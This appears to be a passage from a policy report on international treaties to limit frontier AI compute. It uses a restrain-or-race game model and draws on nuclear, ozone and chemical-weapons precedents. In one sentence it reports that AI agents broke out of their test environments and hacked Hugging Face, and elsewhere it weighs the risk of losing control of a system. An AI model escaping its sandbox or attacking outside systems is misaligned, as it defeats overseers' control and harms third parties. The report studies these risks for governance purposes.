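A ranking also doesn't show how much more one priority matters than another. A government that puts capacity-building first and safety a close second might accept a compute limit in return for a modest amount of help, while one that puts safety last would want much more. The published ranking does not distinguish between them, and nothing in it shows that importing states are indifferent to danger. Barbados, which makes no frontier models, hosted a summit on AI safety in November.

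The split does not match the division between producing and importing states either. Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States at the Dialogue, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Adoption and capacity-building are similar goals, since both mean more people using AI. The sharper disagreement is over who pays, who owns the systems and who sets the conditions. Campaigners who want safety first therefore lack a government ally in the country with the most compute, and they cannot assume that importing governments will support them.

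### A game between two producing states

Even if importing states dropped all their demands, the United States and China could still fail to agree. This can be shown with a simple game in which two producing states each choose either to restrain their frontier AI development or to race ahead. The numbers below measure how much each state values the outcome, with the first state's payoff written first. They are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

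| | Second state restrains | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First state races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the second state faces the same choice. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

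Now suppose the two states sign an agreement. The other side detects a breach with probability *p*, and detection costs the offender *F*. A state that races while the other restrains can expect 4 − *pF*, so restraint holds when

3 > 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* > 1.

An agreement can combine weak inspections with a severe penalty, or good inspections with a mild one, but it fails if either inspections or penalties are absent. Since no court could fine the United States or China, the most realistic penalty is that the other side would start racing too. The size of that penalty depends on how quickly the breach is detected.

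| What happens after detection | Cost *F* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The other side starts racing halfway through, so the offender averages 2.5 instead of 4 | 1.5 | More than 67% |
| The other side starts racing at once, so the offender gets 1 instead of 4 | 3 | More than 33% |
| The other side starts racing at once and adds sanctions worth 2 | 5 | More than 20% |

Mistaken accusations make the agreement harder to sustain. If an honest state has a probability *f* of being wrongly accused and suffering the same penalty *F*, restraint is worth 3 − *fF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*F* > 1. With a penalty of 3, a 50% chance of detection and no false alarms, the left side is 1.5 and the agreement holds. A 20% chance of a false alarm lowers it to (0.5 − 0.2) × 3 = 0.9, and the agreement collapses. Detection methods therefore have to clear honest states as well as catch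 dishonest ones.

Trust still matters when the only penalty is a return to racing, because that threat does not deter a state that expects the other to race anyway. Let *q* be the probability the first state assigns to the second restraining, *p* the chance that cheating is detected, and *F* the size of the penalty. Restraint is then worth 3*q*, while racing is worth *q*(4 − *pF*) + (1 − *q*), so the first state should restrain only if *q* × *pF* > 1. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 3, it must be at least two-thirds sure that the other side will restrain before it signs. Good verification and a credible penalty may therefore be enough to sustain an agreement but not to start one.

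The American lead makes agreement harder. If the United States expected to win a race, it might value mutual racing at 3.5, more than it would get from mutual restraint. If it then breached the agreement, China's return to racing would lower its payoff by only 0.5, so no inspection system could bring *pF* above 1. The United States would need another reason to sign, such as a fear of accidents or of losing its lead later.

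Belief that AI is dangerous could give a state a reason to restrain itself. Suppose a state that races alone has a probability *r* of losing control of its system, which would cut its payoff from 4 to 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *r*), which is less than the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint once *r* exceeds 25%. A government that believed the risk was that high would not want to race against a state that restrained, even without inspectors, though it might still race if it expected the other side to. The scientific dispute about loss of control therefore directly affects the diplomacy, because two governments with the same interests can reach opposite conclusions if they estimate *r* differently.

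### What the game leaves out

The game gives importing states no moves, though they can wreck a deal by hosting a data centre that inspectors cannot enter. If moving the work to a third country cut the chance of detection from 50% to 25%, then with *F* at 3, *pF* would drop from 1.5 to 0.75 and restraint would fail. Importing states could therefore ask for compute or money in return for allowing inspections. The game also leaves out their payoffs. A pact might protect them from a dangerous system but also delay their access to useful ones, and neither producer would have to take that delay into account.

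Suppliers are missing too, although they could punish a breach by refusing to sell replacement chips or machines. CFG, a Brussels think tank, told the Dialogue that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia held the choke points and answered neither to the states that use models nor to those that train them. This is somewhat overstated, because the Dutch and American governments already control some of these companies' exports. Still, a pact between two states would depend on suppliers in several others.

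The game's most serious omission may be the companies. In the game a government decides whether to race, but in practice companies own most of the chips and make most of the decisions, and they do not all want the same thing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that let states check one another's commitments, and suggested starting with something narrow that every country could support, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clement Delangue, who runs the open-source platform Hugging Face, was more worried about the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

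Requests like these can make a deal easier, since a government that wants to restrain its companies has less to fear from companies that have asked for rules. But companies risk little by making such requests before anyone has drafted a rule with specific numbers. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The heads of two leading American developers were therefore asking for more international cooperation than their own government was prepared to accept.

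A company can also cause a breach its government did not intend. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. If something similar happened under a compute agreement, the other side would have to decide whether the government had cheated or the company had been careless. Treating every accident as cheating would cause the false alarms that make restraint less worthwhile, but if every accident were excused, a dishonest government could pass off deliberate breaches as accidents.

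Finally, the game has only one round, but governments deal with each other for years. Suppose a breach is always discovered within a year and ends the agreement for good. A state that values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's then does better by restraining if *d* is greater than one third, and most governments probably value the future that much. But this assumes that next year's game is the same as this year's. If one year of racing could produce a lead that the other side never recovered from, the prospect of future cooperation would do much less to deter a breach.

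## Ways to reach agreement and what past treaties suggest

In the 1950s only a few states had nuclear technology, and in the 1980s a few companies made most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most countries nevertheless joined agreements to control both. Researchers who design compute treaties borrow from these agreements and from the ban on chemical weapons, but some of the reasons governments signed these treaties don't exist for AI.

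### Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency at the UN on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations approved its Statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957, less than four years after the speech. Its job was to spread civilian nuclear technology and make sure that nobody used its help for military purposes. Belfield notes that its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

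The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took more than a decade to negotiate and bring into force. Doyle's *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty* traces it to resolutions that Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began to introduce at the UN in 1958. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

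In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with as many as 25 nuclear-armed states. There are nine today, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many members do not accept that it has left (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Civilian nuclear aid has sometimes contributed to weapons programs. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

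If a state breaks the inspection rules, the IAEA's board can tell the state to correct the problem and can report it to the UN Security Council, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. The board had reported Iran by October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran answered in November that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the United States threatened to attack its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). American and Israeli forces had already attacked sites under IAEA safeguards. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on the threat of force as a last resort. That threat may deter cheating, but as Iran's case shows, it also gives a government a reason to shut inspectors out.

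The bargain is under strain. In May 2026 the parties ended a third consecutive review conference without agreeing on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting disarmament themselves.

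*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the analogy are that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about the danger, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 may be more instructive than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the plan, states would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. By one account in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from catching up.

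The NPT also let the nuclear powers keep their weapons while they negotiated. A compute limit would bind the leading states from the first day, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan.

### The ozone treaties' trade limits and fund

Governments began work on an ozone treaty in 1981. In 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and took effect in January 1989. Its members agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

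Developing countries got an extra ten years to make the cuts, but China and India still did not join, because replacing CFCs would cost money and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

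Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, alternative technologies, and help for developing countries. Only the last could easily be copied for AI. The chemical company DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, but a frontier AI developer has no substitute for compute. A secret training run also leaves no trace like that of CFCs, which scientists in any country can measure in the atmosphere.

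The protocol's procedure for speeding up cuts to chemicals already on its list would suit a compute treaty well, since members could use it to lower a threshold as algorithms improve. If members cannot reach consensus, they can approve a change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds everyone about six months later, without new ratifications.

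### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The United States presented a draft ban on chemical weapons in 1984, after more than a decade of talks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and open their chemical industries to inspection. In return, they get assurance that other members are doing the same, and they can keep trading in chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Non-members face restrictions on buying the more dangerous of these chemicals.

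Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals. Inspectors make about 240 visits to industrial sites in a normal year. A procedure called managed access lets a company cover equipment or remove papers to protect its secrets, as long as it can still show that it is complying. American chemical companies helped shape these procedures and then lobbied for ratification, warning that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate consented to ratification five days before the convention took effect.

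Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. The record on use is worse, as international investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons several times after the country joined in 2013. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

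The ban on poison gas is the most encouraging precedent for inspecting data centres, because it shows that competing companies can accept inspections. But chemical companies had little to lose from the ban, since poison gas was a tiny part of their business, whereas frontier models are the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who has to ratify first

Each agreement had its own rule for when it would take effect:

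| Agreement | First proposal | In force | Who had to ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 1953 | 1957 | 18 states, including three of five named powers |
| NPT | 1958 | 1970 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others |
| Montreal Protocol | 1981, when work on the ozone convention began | 1989 | 11 parties with two thirds of world consumption |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 | 1997 | Any 65 states |

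Under the chemical weapons rule, 65 importing states could bring a compute treaty into force without either main producer. Under the ozone rule, the United States, with over 70% of the world's AI compute, would need only ten small partners, and China could stay out. Requiring both countries by name to ratify, as the NPT did with its three sponsors, would prevent either from being bound without the other, but it would also let either block the treaty. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty required 44 named states to ratify and is still not in force 30 years later. The United States and China are among those that signed but never ratified.

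The pace is also a problem. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of more than 600 in the four years that the IAEA took. A compute treaty would have to take effect faster than any of these agreements did, or include a way to revise its limits before then.

### A framework convention with later protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes starting with a broad treaty. Governments would agree to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and use a legitimate process for decisions that affect everyone. A Conference of the Parties would then oversee talks on separate protocols. The paper suggests nine subjects for these protocols, including access, benefit-sharing,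 military AI and public safety.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would negotiate the safety protocol early. It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no common international rules.
- Developers and users of systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could build and run systems with a higher but tolerable risk.
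- Nobody could build systems with an unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed.

A council of governments would set the limits and decide on sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Scientists would estimate the risk of each type of system, using its training compute as one indicator. If they disagreed, the council would act on the more cautious estimates.

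Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the safety protocol to apply to every country eventually, but a core group could adopt it first. They do not specify the core group, the number of ratifications required or the council's voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide which risks are unacceptable.

A producing state could sign the convention early because signing would impose few duties. Importing states would have the same reason to sign, and would also get a seat at the conference and a chance to negotiate a protocol on benefits. Getting states to join the protocols would be harder. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol. Producing states might similarly stay out of a protocol that required them to pay, while importing states stayed out of one that required inspections. Negotiators could prevent this by making the two protocols take effect only together,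 but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes a framework convention attractive.

Finke would reverse the order of the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention put research first and left limits for later, which is risky when the technology moves quickly. He would start with a compute limit and spend five years negotiating the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. This would protect against delay but require producing states to make the hardest concession first.

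### A club that opens to others

Belfield's plan for an international agency would begin with American allies. Under "Chips for Peace", a plan with similar aims in Hatz's review, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits and withhold chips from states that did not join. Sam Altman's proposed forum would be another starting point.

A club suits the United States because it could write the first rules with friendly governments, and its companies would face similar requirements in each market. Importing states would join to get chips and models, but they might still resent the rules. Hatz notes that critics say both the nuclear regime and clubs of technologically advanced states divide the world into ranks.

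A rival can accept rules it did not write if membership is valuable enough. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, after 15 years of negotiations, because it wanted secure access to foreign markets. Access to advanced chips could be a similar incentive, but American policy is to keep the best chips from China. A club whose members would never sell China those chips would have little to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

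For importing states, a lot depends on whether they get a vote after joining. The IAEA's 35-member board has 13 seats for states chosen for their nuclear capability and 22 for elected members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). A compute club could copy this split, giving the 13 seats to its producers and main suppliers. If major decisions required a two-thirds majority, they would need 24 votes, so neither group could pass one without votes from the other.

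### A US–China agreement later made universal

The NPT is a precedent for this sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in 1967. Other states then negotiated stronger promises on civilian technology and disarmament, regular reviews, and a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty. The superpowers made these concessions because the treaty would have achieved little unless other states signed.

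Importing states would have some of the same leverage over a US–China compute agreement, because a state that did not sign could host training runs that the United States and China had banned at home. But Scher and colleagues' draft would only let importing states suggest amendments, a smaller concession than the NPT's negotiators made. To get willing partners, the United States and China would have to leave parts of the text open to negotiation.

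Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign first and then press others to follow. He also assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as though it fears AI that much.

An exit clause could make it easier for either country to go first. Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. This would help a state that feared being overtaken by a non-member, but it would also weaken the agreement, because a state that had kept 100,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP within five months of giving notice. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and the surrender of large clusters, which is safer but gives a cautious government less reason to sign.

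### Narrow deals first

Costa Rica suggested at the Geneva Dialogue that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House explains that this would include shared terms, comparable risk categories, common documentation and compatible incident reports. Britain's Manchester Compact and the framework that Guterres wants within a year could also begin with incident reporting.

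Producing states could accept this because their companies already report to several authorities and would save money by reporting only once. Importing states would get warnings about the systems they use, if someone helped pay for staff to act on them. Few governments would have to change their plans.

It is less clear how such deals would lead to a compute limit. In 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, so these small agreements may have been more a result of a new willingness to cooperate than a cause of it. Incident reports could still have a direct effect if they showed that developers were losing control of their systems more often than governments had assumed. A government might then decide that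 winning the race was too dangerous.

### Following one combined bargain

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a narrow treaty on extreme risks, linked to funded access for countries that cannot build frontier models. The treaty would cover systems that take at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and have abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Each country would keep its own rules on other matters. The Dialogue would host the negotiations, and the Panel would review the threshold. The Panel cannot recommend policy today, so it would need a new mandate from the General Assembly.

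In one possible agreement, producing states would license these training runs and admit inspectors. Importing states would also admit inspectors, declare their large data centres and refuse to host unlicensed runs. In return, importing states would get access to shared computing pools, open models and a fund.

Three pools of 10,000 H100s each, shared by the 150 or so countries without an AI computing hub, would cost about $1 billion in chips at launch prices. The computing time would be worth $370 million to $740 million a year at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise $680 million a year. Producing states could therefore afford the access part of the bargain without much difficulty.

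In return, they would get inspections in importing states, which would make it harder for developers to move forbidden work abroad. American companies would also sell many of the chips for the pools, though China would probably want some of the orders to go to Huawei.

However, the pools and the fund would not change the mind of a government that expects to win a race. Even a government that wanted restraint would not want to act alone, so the treaty should take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it. US ratification would require 67 Senate votes if every senator voted.

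Importing states would first ask whether their access was guaranteed. Stauffacher says many people in the global South think the NPT's promise of civilian technology was poorly kept, so he wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early". The American suspension of Anthropic's models in June makes this concern more urgent. The pools could receive their chips and copies of the models before any inspections began, and the fund could collect several years' money in advance. A clause could let an importing state suspend inspections if a producing state cut off its access.

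The United States might accept a limited guarantee that lets it withhold its newest models but not disable chips or models it has already delivered. The pools should also be spread across several regions. Stauffacher reports that attacks on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

States with large data centres would want different terms. If a host with 10,000 H100s gave up a Chinese customer that used a third of its computing time, it would lose about 17 times the value of one country's share in a pool of the same size, so pooled computing would not make up for the loss. A reliable supply of chips, together with clear rules on which customers the host could keep, might be enough.

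The threshold creates a harder conflict, because lowering it would make it more effective but make the bargain less attractive to importing states. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would not restrict a poor importing state, since even an entire pool could not reach it in a year, but it would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A limit of 10^24 would cover far more of the danger, but a member could no longer use its whole yearly share for a single training run. The ozone treaty's voting procedure could help, because a majority of importing states would have to approve each reduction and could demand more computing time or better models before agreeing.
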